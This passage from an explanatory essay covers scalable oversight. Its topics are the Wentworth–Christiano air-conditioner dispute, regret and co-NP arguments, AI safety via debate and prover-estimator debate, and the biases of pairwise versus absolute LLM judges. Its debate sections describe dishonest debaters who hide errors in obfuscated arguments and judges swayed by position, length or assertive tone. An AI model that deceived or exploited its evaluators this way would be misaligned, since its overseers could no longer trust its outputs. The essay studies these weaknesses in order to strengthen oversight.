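Wentworth then found that the US Department of Energy's official rating gave 80% of the weight to a test at 83°F outdoors and 80°F indoors. Leaking air does little harm when it is only three degrees warmer than the room. Christiano agreed that this weighting was generous to one-hose units, but still thought 25% to 30% was about right for typical use. Another commenter, Habryka, accepted a loss of 20% to 30% but noted that most of the top-ranked Amazon listings didn't use the updated ratings, so buyers were probably misled anyway.

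### The test and its error bars

Wentworth published a plan to test the claim in *Preregistration* (Wentworth, 2022). The test would measure the difference between outdoor and indoor temperatures once the room's temperature had settled. Wentworth put about 90% probability on this difference being at least 50% larger with two hoses than with one, and expected it to be about double. Christiano expected it to be 33% to 43% larger, equivalent to a 25% to 30% loss from using one hose.

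Wentworth attached a cardboard second hose to a one-hose unit and ran it in a bedroom both with and without the extra hose. Thermometers hung in each corner, in the middle of each wall and from the center of the ceiling. It was 85°F to 88°F outdoors for most of the testing. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (Wentworth, 2022) gives these differences between outdoor and indoor temperature:

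| Fan setting | One hose | Two hoses | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20.6°F | 22.7°F | 10% |
| High | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% |

Both predictions were too high. But the room was 13.1°F cooler than outdoors even with the unit off, perhaps because it warmed up slowly or because neighboring rooms kept it cool. The planned measure therefore included a lot of cooling that the air conditioner hadn't done.

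Wentworth then compared the indoor temperatures with the temperature when the unit was off. On the high fan setting, one hose had cooled the room by 2.6°F and two hoses by 5.1°F, about twice as much. Wentworth hadn't preregistered this analysis and told readers to be suspicious of it for that reason.

One problem was that Wentworth had run the test, with the unit off, in the evening, when it was only 82°F outdoors. A commenter allowed for this by subtracting 13.1°F from each figure in the table. Two hoses then did about 60% better than one on the high setting and 30% better on the low one, and Christiano's predicted range lies between those two figures. Another commenter tried to correct for the room's temperature not having settled and again found that two hoses were about twice as good, but that calculation depended on temperature changes of less than a degree.

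Wentworth acknowledged large error bars without calculating them. Temperatures in different parts of the room varied by 2.5°F to 3.0°F, about as much as the whole effect of the one-hose unit, although the pattern was stable over time. One commenter pointed out that buildings take about a day to adjust to a change in temperature, so each test should have run for longer than that. The commenter had also once run an experiment with fairly expensive equipment and still had errors of around 1°C. Wentworth measured only 1.4°C of cooling with one hose and 2.8°C with two. If each figure could be off by 1°C in either direction, two hoses could be anything from slightly worse than one to more than nine times as good.

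Nobody measured humidity, which matters because the unit uses energy to condense moisture from the outdoor air that leaks in. After a commenter raised this point, Christiano increased the estimated loss to 35–40%. That would make a two-hose unit roughly 54–67% better, while Wentworth's "twice as good" implies a loss of 50%. The two had moved closer together, though Christiano said the test itself had changed little.

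Other commenters argued that buyers might reasonably prefer one hose even if two worked much better. With one hose, the unit cooled the room to about 66°F, which is colder than many people want. Wentworth estimated that a second hose would cost no more than $20, but a well-designed two-hose unit also needs an extra fan and more internal ducting, which add noise and weight. One commenter knew about the problem and bought a one-hose unit anyway because it was cheaper and had only one hose to reattach each day.

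Another commenter checked a large Dutch retailer and found that only 3 of the 694 models labeled by number of hoses had two hoses. The commenter thought this showed that the market was meeting buyers' needs, since the Netherlands has few hot days. But two-hose models would also be rare if Wentworth's theory were right, because companies have little reason to sell a better design if buyers don't notice the difference.

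The evidence fairly clearly favors two hoses, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain. The evidence is even weaker on whether buyers were making a mistake, because the test didn't measure how much they value extra cooling compared with price, noise and convenience.

### Whether evaluating is easier than producing

The researchers cared about air conditioners because they disagreed about how well people would notice problems with AI. Wentworth concluded that important problems often go unnoticed, and that trial and error can't fix them until somebody notices them. But Wentworth had picked the example to illustrate this view, and *Preregistration* concedes that even a successful test would be only weak evidence for it.

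Christiano drew a different lesson. The original estimate had overlooked a consideration that roughly halves the loss, and came out about right only because another error canceled the oversight. Christiano expected to miss similar things when reasoning about AI, even after hundreds of hours of thought. But the missing consideration was easy to appreciate once a commenter had raised it, which Christiano connected with the view that verifying work is easier than generating it.

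*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, also by Wentworth, traces that view to problems in NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. For example, checking a password is easier than guessing it, and checking the solution to an equation is easier than finding it. These problems can't show that checking is easy in general, because a problem is in NP only if its solutions are easy to check.

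People who think recognizing good work is usually easier than producing it can point to everyday experience. Almost anyone can tell whether a bottle leaks, but few people could make one. Mathematicians and physicists often recognize a good idea they would never have come up with themselves. Checking can be difficult and error-prone and still be much easier than producing the work.

The other side answers that the qualities people can easily check rarely include everything they care about. A chair may feel comfortable at first and cause a sore neck months later, and its owner may not realize that the chair is the cause. Wentworth returned to the disagreement in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024).

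A more abstract argument for pessimism is that few of the possible proposals that look good are good, so choosing whatever looks best will mostly select bad ones. But this reasoning would apply equally to proposals written by people, and it doesn't account for the evaluator's skill. People also don't pick their proposals at random from everything that looks convincing.

The experiments on shoppers give both sides some support. People changed their choices after a few words about other uses for their money, so they could recognize a better alternative when prompted, but many never thought of it without the prompt. An evaluator who sees a single output also has to think of the alternative unaided, so being able to recognize it easily is little help.

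### From shoppers to trained evaluators

There is little direct evidence on whether expertise helps. Maguire and colleagues planned to compare experts with other people but found too few studies to do so. One article they included tested experts in health-care decisions, who decided whether to invest in a new health-care program. That task is closer to reviewing a research plan than to buying a DVD.

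Trained evaluators may do better than shoppers because they see many outputs for similar tasks and learn what a good one looks like. A reviewer dividing a fixed budget among competing proposals also knows that funding one means rejecting another. But a labeler who uses an error checklist to grade a single answer has neither advantage. Training in careful criticism may not help much, since students who listed pros and cons responded to the reminder about as much as those who didn't.

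The form could easily include a question about what else the laboratory could do with the money, but an evaluator could answer it honestly and still approve Plan A, because thinking of Plan B might take as much expertise as writing it. A reminder of this kind could work in the shopping experiments because everyone knows roughly what $15 or $300 will buy. An evaluator who lacks the expertise to think of Plan B would need somebody else to find it and show it to them.

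## Checking that an output works versus checking that nothing is much better

Showing an evaluator a better plan, Plan B, is enough to prove that Plan A is not the best choice. Proving that Plan B is the best choice is harder, because the proof has to cover plans the evaluator hasn't seen and perhaps nobody has thought of.

### One plan or every plan

"This plan meets the requirements" is a claim about one plan, and a reviewer can settle it by reading that plan. "No available plan is much better" is a claim about every plan in the comparison set. If $S$ is the comparison set, $v(b)$ is the value of plan $b$, and $d$ is the largest shortfall the laboratory will accept, then plan $a$ is good enough when

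$$v(b) \le v(a) + d \quad \text{for every } b \text{ in } S$$

Equivalently, the regret from choosing $a$ is at most $d$. A single plan that breaks the inequality refutes the claim, but plans that satisfy it prove the claim only if they make up the whole set.

Complexity theory describes this asymmetry using two classes of yes-or-no questions, NP and co-NP. Questions in NP have a short, quickly checked proof for every "yes", and questions in co-NP have one for every "no". "Can this bag hold goods worth at least $40?" is in NP, because a suitable packing proves the "yes". "Is every possible packing worth less than $40?" is in co-NP, because the same packing proves the "no". A "yes" to the second question may have no short proof. Most complexity theorists expect this to be true of some co-NP questions, which would leave a very long search as the only general way to confirm a "yes".

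### Packing a bag

A traveler has a bag that holds 10 kg and three items to choose from. Item X weighs 6 kg and is worth 30. Items Y and Z weigh 5 kg each and are worth 24 each. Five combinations fit, counting the empty bag:

| Contents | Weight | Value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 kg | 0 | 48 |
| X | 6 kg | 30 | 18 |
| Y | 5 kg | 24 | 24 |
| Z | 5 kg | 24 | 24 |
| Y and Z | 10 kg | 48 | 0 |

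Suppose the traveler packs X alone. A critic who looks for broken rules finds none. A more ambitious critic tries adding an item or swapping one for another. Adding Y or Z would bring the weight to 11 kg, which is over the limit, and replacing X with either would cut the value from 30 to 24. X alone is therefore a local optimum, meaning that no single addition or one-for-one swap improves it. Yet Y and Z together are worth 48. To get there one edit at a time, the traveler would first have to accept a bag worth only 24, which a critic who recommends only improvements would never suggest.

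Critics try small edits because there are few to check. A packing chosen from 50 items has at most 650 possible additions and one-for-one swaps, but the items can be combined in over a quadrillion ways. A critic who checks all the additions and swaps and finds no improvement has ruled out only those changes.

Passing this test doesn't limit the loss, either. Suppose X weighed 10 kg and was still worth 30, and the alternatives were a hundred items, each weighing 100 grams and worth 29. X alone would still pass, although the hundred small items would all fit in the bag and be worth 2,900 together.

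Likewise, a research plan that no larger sample or different instrument would improve may be only the best version of a poor idea.

### Naming a rival or proving a limit

Someone who suspects that taking only X is a poor choice can suggest taking Y and Z instead. Anyone can then add up the weights and values and see that the traveler is giving up at least 18 in value.

Another approach is to prove an upper limit on what any packing could be worth. Suppose the traveler could cut the items into pieces. X is worth 5 per kilogram and the others 4.8, so the best packing would take all of X and fill the remaining 4 kg with four-fifths of Y:

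$$30 + 4 \times 4.8 = 49.2$$

Every packing of whole items also obeys these looser rules, so we know that none can be worth more than 49.2 without having to list them. Y and Z are therefore at most 1.2, or 2.5%, below the best. In fact, they are the best, because each item's value is a multiple of 6, so the next possible total above 48 is 54, which exceeds the limit.

For X alone, the limit shows that the loss is at most 19.2, but not whether there is any loss. Without Z, the limit would still be 49.2, because the calculation uses only X and part of Y, but X alone would then be the best packing available, with a regret of zero. An upper limit can therefore show that a choice is close to the best, but showing that a choice is poor requires a better option, or at least a proof that one exists.

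The traveler can tell, without examining every combination, that the regret from packing X alone is at least 18 (from the rival) and at most 19.2 (from the limit).

### Where limits come from

The bag problem has a useful limit because its description includes everything that matters: each item's weight and value, and the bag's capacity. Allowing fractions made the problem easier, so the best answer could not be lower. Scheduling and routing software works in much the same way, and often reports how far its solution could be from the best possible one. Physics also provides limits. An engineer can compare an engine's efficiency with the maximum that thermodynamics allows for its operating temperatures, without knowing how to build a better engine.

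Open-ended plans rarely have a useful upper limit on how good an alternative could be. Nobody can list every research plan a laboratory might carry out, and no formula gives a plan's value. The limits that do exist tend to be far too high. For example, a treatment can't prevent more deaths than the disease causes. If a disease kills 100,000 people a year and the plan under review would prevent 500 of those deaths, this limit allows for a plan 200 times as good but doesn't show whether one exists.

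Breaking the evaluation into smaller questions may not make it easier. Saunders and colleagues, whose critics looked for flaws in summaries, give the example of asking how to solve climate change. Judging an answer may raise complex economic questions, and answering those may require predicting the effects of climate change. They conclude that some tasks may have no form of assistance that is easier to evaluate than the task itself.

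For most plans, then, evaluators who want to detect a large loss need somebody to supply a rival.

### Debate as a source of rivals

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to argue against each other. Two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person judges which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss.

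One of their examples is the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Someone who sees only the answer "Alaska" can't tell whether a better one exists. In the debate, an agent named Alice answers Alaska, and another named Bob answers Bali. If the judge can rank any two destinations, Bob can beat every answer except the best one by naming somewhere better. Alice can therefore win only by starting with the best destination, and the judge never has to review every destination.

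The agents can also argue about whether the rival is available. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks.

However, Alice is not allowed to switch to a new answer partway through. If she responded to Bali by proposing Hawaii, Bob should still win, because Bali was enough to refute Alaska. A single debate can therefore establish that Bali is better than Alaska, but not that Bali is the best choice, since Hawaii might be better than both. Irving and colleagues rely on training to fix this, since an agent that keeps losing to Hawaii should learn to propose it at the start.

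### What the judge accepts as an objection

Irving and colleagues compare methods of training AI to classes of problems in complexity theory. They replace the human judge with $H$, a program that can make only quick checks, and assume that the agents have unlimited computing power. Learning from correct answers that people supply corresponds to problems the judge could solve alone. Learning from people's verdicts on outputs corresponds to NP, because the judge only has to check a solution that the agent found. A debate with one statement from each side corresponds to questions of the form

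$$\exists x\, \forall y:\ H(q, x, y) = 1$$

In words, the question $q$ has an answer $x$ that the judge accepts whatever reply $y$ the opponent gives. Questions of this form make up the class $\Sigma_2 P$, one level above NP. Debates whose length can grow with the size of the question reach PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues stress that this is only an analogy and don't expect practical systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

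Saunders and colleagues apply the same analogy, with $y$ as a critique. The aim is to find an answer that has no critique a person would recognize as valid. They place training on people's unaided evaluations at the first level and a two-step debate at the second.

The formula doesn't specify what counts as a successful reply. Suppose the question is how to pack the bag and the answer is X alone. If $H$ accepts only complaints about broken rules, no reply can defeat that answer, but if $H$ also accepts a more valuable packing as an objection, "Y and Z" defeats it. Moving up a level lets the judge rely on a much more powerful search for objections, but it doesn't change which objections count.

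### What an opponent needs

Bob has a reason to mention Bali because the judge rewards the more useful answer. A debate about a computer program may not give a debater the same reason to offer a better alternative. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes one agent that writes a change to a program and another that reviews the change and tries to point out flaws. If the judge counts only flaws, the reviewer gains nothing by writing a faster program, even if it could easily do so.

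Bob also has to be able to find the rival. Irving and colleagues hope that agents trained by debate would be about as strong as agents trained without any safety measures. Even then, if both debaters were copies of a model that would never think of Bali, neither would bring it up, and Alaska could win by default.

Finally, the judge has to be able to compare the two options. Alice could argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward an agent that admits ignorance and shows that the ignorance is justified, because otherwise judges would reward confident guesses. But if judges accept Alice's argument too often, debates won't settle anything. Her argument would often be reasonable for research plans in different fields, where even experts may not know which plan is worth more. Judges may also side with whatever they already believe (belief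 bias), and a single debate may not contain the argument that would change their minds.

The only experiment in the original proposal for debate tested correctness. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and argued for different labels by revealing pixels, and a third program chose between the labels after seeing only six pixels. This judge was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% of the time with pixels the debaters chose. This suggests that debate can help a judge who sees only part of the evidence. But only one label was right for each image, so the experiment didn't test whether debaters bring forward the better of two sound options.

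### What debate theory guarantees

Later theory has focused on debaters with limited computing power. In the original framework, an honest debater might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which quickly becomes impossible as problems grow. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, which grows far more slowly, and can win even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that these protocols solve a more limited class of problems.

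Another difficulty is obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater presents a long argument containing a mistake that neither side may be able to locate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* introduces a method meant to address this. One agent, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then picks a probability that it says is wrong and states whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

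An honest estimator can defeat any incorrect argument in this way. For correct arguments to win reliably, they must also be stable, which roughly means that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. Without stability, the method remains safe but may stop being useful, which can be the whole problem when the concern is opportunity cost. If Plan B is worth more than Plan A, but small errors in the estimates would overturn the case for it, the true claim might fail to win and the laboratory would stay with Plan A.

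These results are about defending true claims and defeating false ones, and they don't ensure that a debater with limited computing power will find the best rival. Finding it may take an enormous search, even for a bag with a few hundred items. The results help most once somebody has found Plan B and has to convince a judge that it is better.

### A correct method that stood for 56 years

Matrix multiplication provides an example of an error-free method that was not the best one possible. Matrices are grids of numbers, and multiplying two 4×4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Treating a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 grid of smaller matrices and using his method twice reduces the count to 7 × 7 = 49. Anyone can confirm that this works by multiplying out the formulas,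 and a critic could have done so every year for decades and correctly found no errors, even though a better method existed.

Google DeepMind (2025) announced in May that its system AlphaEvolve had found a method with 48 multiplications. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to computer programs and automatic tests to score the results. It started from a minimal skeleton of code and developed an optimization program over 15 rounds of changes, and that program found the new method. Checking the 48-multiplication method is as routine as checking Strassen's, so presenting it was enough to show that Strassen's method was not the best available.

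Removing one multiplication out of 49 saves only 2%, but the saving compounds when a computer applies the method repeatedly to the blocks of a larger matrix. Matrices with about a million rows and columns allow ten rounds, which would cut the number of multiplications by about 19%. The time saved could be quite different, because additions and moving data also take time.

Whether 48 was new depends on which methods it is compared with. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, an online post, points out that a method published by Shmuel Winograd in 1968 already needed only 48 multiplications. Winograd's method assumes that $ab = ba$, which is true of ordinary numbers but not of matrices, so it can't be applied repeatedly to blocks the way Strassen's can. For a single pair of 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers, AlphaEvolve's method therefore saves no multiplications over Winograd's.

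AlphaEvolve's version used complex numbers. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic soon found one that doesn't, in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025). Researchers have since reduced the number of other operations. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version with 204 additions, subtractions and scalings by a constant. The University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, part of a catalog of such methods, lists one variant for its low operation count and another for its accuracy, so the best choice depends on which of these the user values more.

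### Where the record stands

The record for 4×4 matrices is still 48 multiplications. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists finding a method with 47 as an unsolved problem and describes 48 as unlikely to be the minimum. A few years before AlphaEvolve's result, AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, found a 47-multiplication method for arithmetic in which $1 + 1 = 0$.

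The best proven lower limit for multiplying 4×4 matrices is 34 multiplications, according to *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2026). Smaller matrices have tighter limits. Mathematicians have known since 1971 that 2×2 matrices need 7 multiplications. For 3×3 matrices, *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026) cites an October 2026 proof that at least 21 are needed, and another proof that the minimum is exactly 23 when $1 + 1 = 0$.

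| Size | Fewest multiplications known | Proven lower limit | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 3×3 | 23 | 21 | 2 |
| 4×4 | 48 | 34 | 14 |

Regret here is the number of multiplications an algorithm uses beyond the minimum possible. Strassen's algorithm uses 49. Its regret is at least 1, because another algorithm uses 48, and at most 15, because no algorithm can use fewer than 34.

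Like packing X alone, the 48-multiplication method can leave a limited search stuck. One way to search for better methods is to make "flips", which rewrite two of the products when they share a factor. *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* (2026) reports that none of the 3,384 places where a flip might apply allowed one. A search that uses only flips therefore can't continue once it reaches this method, but that is no evidence against a method with 47 multiplications.

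A failed search is also weak evidence that nothing better exists. In *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms*, a neural network searched for multiplication methods of various lengths. None of its 400 runs at length 48 found a method, although one of that length exists.

Multiplying two very large $n \times n$ matrices takes roughly $n^{\omega}$ operations, and mathematicians want to know how small the exponent $\omega$ can be. Strassen's method gives about 2.81, and by 2024 researchers had lowered the best known exponent to about 2.371. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The proof was unusual because it showed that better methods exist without constructing one. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a review of OpenAI's results, notes that the proof gives no matrix size at which such a method would be competitive.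 *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) then supplied an explicit method with the same exponent, and Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, explained a version of the proof that works for every field, meaning every number system with the usual rules of arithmetic.

On November 24, OpenAI released a proof that no method of multiplying matrices can have an exponent below 9/4. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the proof starts by assuming such a method exists. It then shows that anyone who had the method could repeatedly compress a certain kind of network until it was smaller than another proof shows it can be. This rules out every better method, including those nobody has thought of. In *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit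 bridge* (2026), the website Go Check Yourself reports that it rebuilt the computer-checked version of the proof and that two separate checking programs accepted it.

Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so the best possible method is worse than they had hoped. OpenAI's proof also gives a lower bound for each matrix size, but it doesn't settle the 4×4 case, where the bound is only 12 multiplications or divisions. That is well below the lower bound of 34 already known for methods of Strassen's kind.

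## How comparative ranking works and where it fails

Once someone has proposed an alternative to Plan A, an evaluator has to compare the two. The simplest way is a pairwise comparison, in which a judge, either a person or a language model, sees two outputs and picks the better one. Developers already use these judgments to train reward models and to rank models on public leaderboards.

### From verdicts to scores

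A single verdict gives a winner but no score. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns many verdicts into scores. Each output $i$ has a score $s_i$, and the chance that $i$ beats $j$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

Two outputs with equal scores each have an even chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance, a lead of 2 gives it 88%, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%.

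In practice, the evaluator has the verdicts and needs to work back to the scores. If $W_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ beat $j$, the scores that make the observed verdicts most likely are the ones that maximize

$$\sum_{i} \sum_{j \neq i} W_{ij} \ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

Suppose essay Q beats essay P in three comparisons out of four, and essay R beats Q in three out of four. The odds are 3 to 1 each time, so Q's best-fitting lead over P is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, and R has the same lead over Q. R leads P by about 2.2, so it should win 90% of comparisons with P, even though nobody has compared the two.

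Filling in missing comparisons saves a lot of work, because 100 outputs form 4,950 pairs. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reports that counting wins works almost as well as fitting scores when judges compare every pair. When they compare only some pairs, fitted scores do slightly better.

The scores show how reliably judges prefer one output to another, not how much more it is worth. If every judge prefers Plan B to Plan A, the verdicts are the same whether Plan B is worth 40 or 11. (No finite score gap fits unanimous verdicts best, because a larger gap always makes them more likely.) The laboratory would learn that Plan A is worse, but someone would still have to estimate the plans' values to find that the regret is 30.

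### Preferring an output without naming a defect

The formula needs only the winner of each comparison. The judge doesn't have to give a reason, so a ranking can reflect things the judge notices but can't put into words. For example, Saunders and colleagues' model could identify some summaries as worse in ways that its critiques didn't convey.

| | Looking for defects | Comparing outputs |
|---|---|---|
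| What the evaluator receives | The task and one output | The task and at least two outputs |
| What the evaluator returns | A list of defects, or a score based on them | A winner, or a ranking after several comparisons |
| Two flawless outputs | Both get the same mark | The more valuable one can win |
| Plans A and B | Plan A does better because it has no defects | Plan B wins if the judge recognizes its value |
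| Plan A alone | Full marks | No verdict |

Seeing two options together also helps people judge qualities that are hard to assess alone, as in the dinnerware experiment. But evaluators need instructions to choose the plan that is worth more, not the one with fewer defects.

Unexplained verdicts have drawbacks too. Plan A's author learns that the plan lost but not how to improve it. A second reviewer can check whether a critic's complaint is valid, but can't check a bare preference the same way. The judge might have seen that Plan B was more valuable, or might just have liked its confident tone.

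### Why ranking can't show that every option is poor

Adding the same constant $c$ to every score changes nothing that a judge could observe:

$$(s_i + c) - (s_j + c) = s_i - s_j$$

If the chance that one output beats another depends only on the difference between their scores, adding a constant $c$ to every score doesn't change it, so no number of comparisons can reveal $c$. Evaluators have to set the zero point by convention, for instance by making the average score zero. The best of several poor plans can then have the same score as the best of several excellent ones.

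Suppose the laboratory compares Plan A, worth 10, with two rivals worth 8 and 6. Plan A wins both comparisons, and the laboratory chooses it without learning that Plan B was available. The regret has two parts:

$$\text{regret} = (v_{\text{available}} - v_{\text{supplied}}) + (v_{\text{supplied}} - v_{\text{chosen}})$$

Here $v_{\text{available}}$ is the value of the best plan the laboratory could have carried out, $v_{\text{supplied}}$ is the value of the best plan the judge saw, and $v_{\text{chosen}}$ is the value of the plan the laboratory chose. The loss is $(40 - 10) + (10 - 10) = 30$. Because the judge made no mistakes, a better judge would not have reduced the loss.

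The laboratory can partly set the zero point by including an option whose value it already knows, such as doing nothing or repeating last year's project. If last year's project was worth 15, it should beat all three plans, and the laboratory would learn that all three are poor. If it was worth 9, Plan A would beat it, and the laboratory would still not know that a plan worth 40 existed.

### Where the rivals come from

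The cheapest rivals are further attempts by the same model. If a model writes something like Plan B with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of getting it at least once in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p$ at 1%, the chance is about 10% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100. Further attempts don't help if $p$ is zero, and the laboratory usually won't know whether it is. If it thinks $p$ is equally likely to be 2% or zero, its chance of seeing Plan B after 100 attempts is 43%, and more attempts can't raise that above 50%.

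Other models may produce different plans, but these plans overlap more than you might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a study in which models gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions, even across model families. Another study found that models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks.

People can supply alternatives that models miss, like the reference solutions in SWE-Opt, but human work costs more and may not exist for a new task. Earlier solutions are easy to obtain and often have known results, but comparing an output with them only shows whether it improves on past work. Compared only with earlier methods, Strassen's method would have looked like the best of its kind for 56 years.

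Judges can share a blind spot as well. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k - 1)\bar{\phi}}$$

where $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with similarly correlated errors could never raise this above 2.6. All nine disagreed with the majority on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Some of these "errors" may have been reasonable, because the test deliberately included items that people disagree about. The result was similar when the judges chose between two answers, so nine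 models preferring Plan A is much weaker evidence than nine independent opinions.

### Comparing versus scoring

The main alternative to pairwise comparison is an absolute score, for which the judge rates each output alone. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested both using a measure closely related to regret. Recovery is the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge captures:

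$$\text{recovery} = \frac{v_{\text{judge}} - v_{\text{random}}}{v_{\text{best}} - v_{\text{random}}}$$

The $v$ terms are the average values of the judge's choice, a random choice and the best choice. Rearranging the formula shows that the judge's average regret is $(1 - \text{recovery})$ times the regret from choosing at random.

GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of answers, and Landesberg compared its choices with reference ratings. Scoring each answer from 0 to 100 and choosing the higher score removed 21.1% of the regret from random choice, while comparing the answers directly removed 61.2%. Much of the difference came from ties, since GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 59.8% of pairs. In tied pairs whose reference ratings differed, GPT-5 nearly always picked a winner when it saw the answers together, and it was right 78.5% of the time. Its comparisons were right 66.3% of the time when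 the answers were close in quality and 94.1% when they were far apart.

These figures somewhat overstate how well both methods work, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. The advantage of comparing also disappeared in a smaller test, where the judge chose among four answers. GPT-5 recovered 68.6% of the possible gain by comparing every pair and 79.8% by scoring, and comparing used about twice as much text. That test had only 40 prompts, but a weaker judge tested on 100 prompts also did better by scoring.

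Choosing among several attempts by one model may be especially hard. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, Landesberg found a recovery of 43.6% when the four answers came from Llama models with different sizes and instructions, but only 2.2% when all four came from the same model with the same instructions. The lower figure is based on just 24 prompts and a different set of reference ratings, so it is only tentative evidence.

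Comparison seems to make judges agree more with one another. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated how reliably one judge could tell AI systems apart if it had unlimited test questions. More questions can't remove a judge's lasting preference for particular systems, so reliability has a ceiling of

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ measures how much the systems differ overall and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ measures how much individual judges disagree about particular systems. For absolute scores, the ceiling ranged from 0.60 to 0.79 across four sets of questions. It rose to between 0.80 and 0.93 when Anand dropped three judges, including a weak one and an outdated one. For pairwise comparisons, it was 0.99. The pairwise test covered only 11 systems, so its advantage over scores from good judges may be small. Judges who agree can also all be wrong,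 as Kohli's panel often was.

*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that comparing papers matched human scores better than rating them individually, but the advantage disappeared after a correction for where each method placed its scores on the scale. Individual rating had apparently ordered the papers about as well as comparison did. This correction may not work when many outputs get the same score, because rescaling can't separate ties. In Landesberg's tests of five judges, rescaling the scores while keeping their order did not improve recovery.

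### Position, length and tone

Anand found that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when the same judges saw it second. For one system, the difference was 25 points. The median improvement in 53 published comparisons of this kind was smaller, at 7 points. Evaluators can judge each pair in both orders and average the results, but only about 16% of the papers Anand audited reported controlling for order.

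Biases toward length and tone are harder to balance out than position bias, because an answer keeps its length and tone when the order is swapped. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four open-weight models choose between two answers, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its content. The judges changed their preference about 35% of the time when they compared the answers directly and 9% of the time when they scored them separately. All three styles had similar effects.

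The researchers also tested judges on pairs of answers that followed the formatting instructions equally well. Judges gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. When one answer broke an instruction but sounded more assertive, direct comparison became much less accurate, while scoring remained reliable.

This is the best evidence here for absolute scores, at least when the task has clear requirements. Some of their stability may come from the same ties that hurt them in Landesberg's test. A judge that gives most answers the same score is hard to sway with a change of tone, but it also misses many differences in value.

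### How easily verdicts change

People often disagree about which of two answers is better. *MindTailor* (2026) cites an earlier finding that two people gave the same verdict about 81% of the time when neither declared a tie, and 63% when ties were included. A model that disagrees with a person about a fifth of the time may therefore be doing about as well as another person would.

A model can also give different verdicts when it repeats the same comparison. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two older models compare 29 pairs of answers, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict for that pair, though some of these changes may have been due to the order of the answers, which varied between runs. It took 11 runs on average for the majority to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. Judges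 picked winners even when their own scores showed almost no difference, so a verdict between two nearly flawless answers may mean very little. *TrustJudge* (2025) proposes reporting how often a judge's scores and comparisons conflict.

Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that such inconsistency often does little harm. In the Bradley-Terry model, the two possible verdicts on a pair differ in log-likelihood by the gap between the outputs' scores, $|s_i - s_j|$. If the scores are close, either verdict fits almost equally well, and errors tend to average out. A wrong verdict on outputs whose scores are far apart is much stronger evidence of a bad judge.

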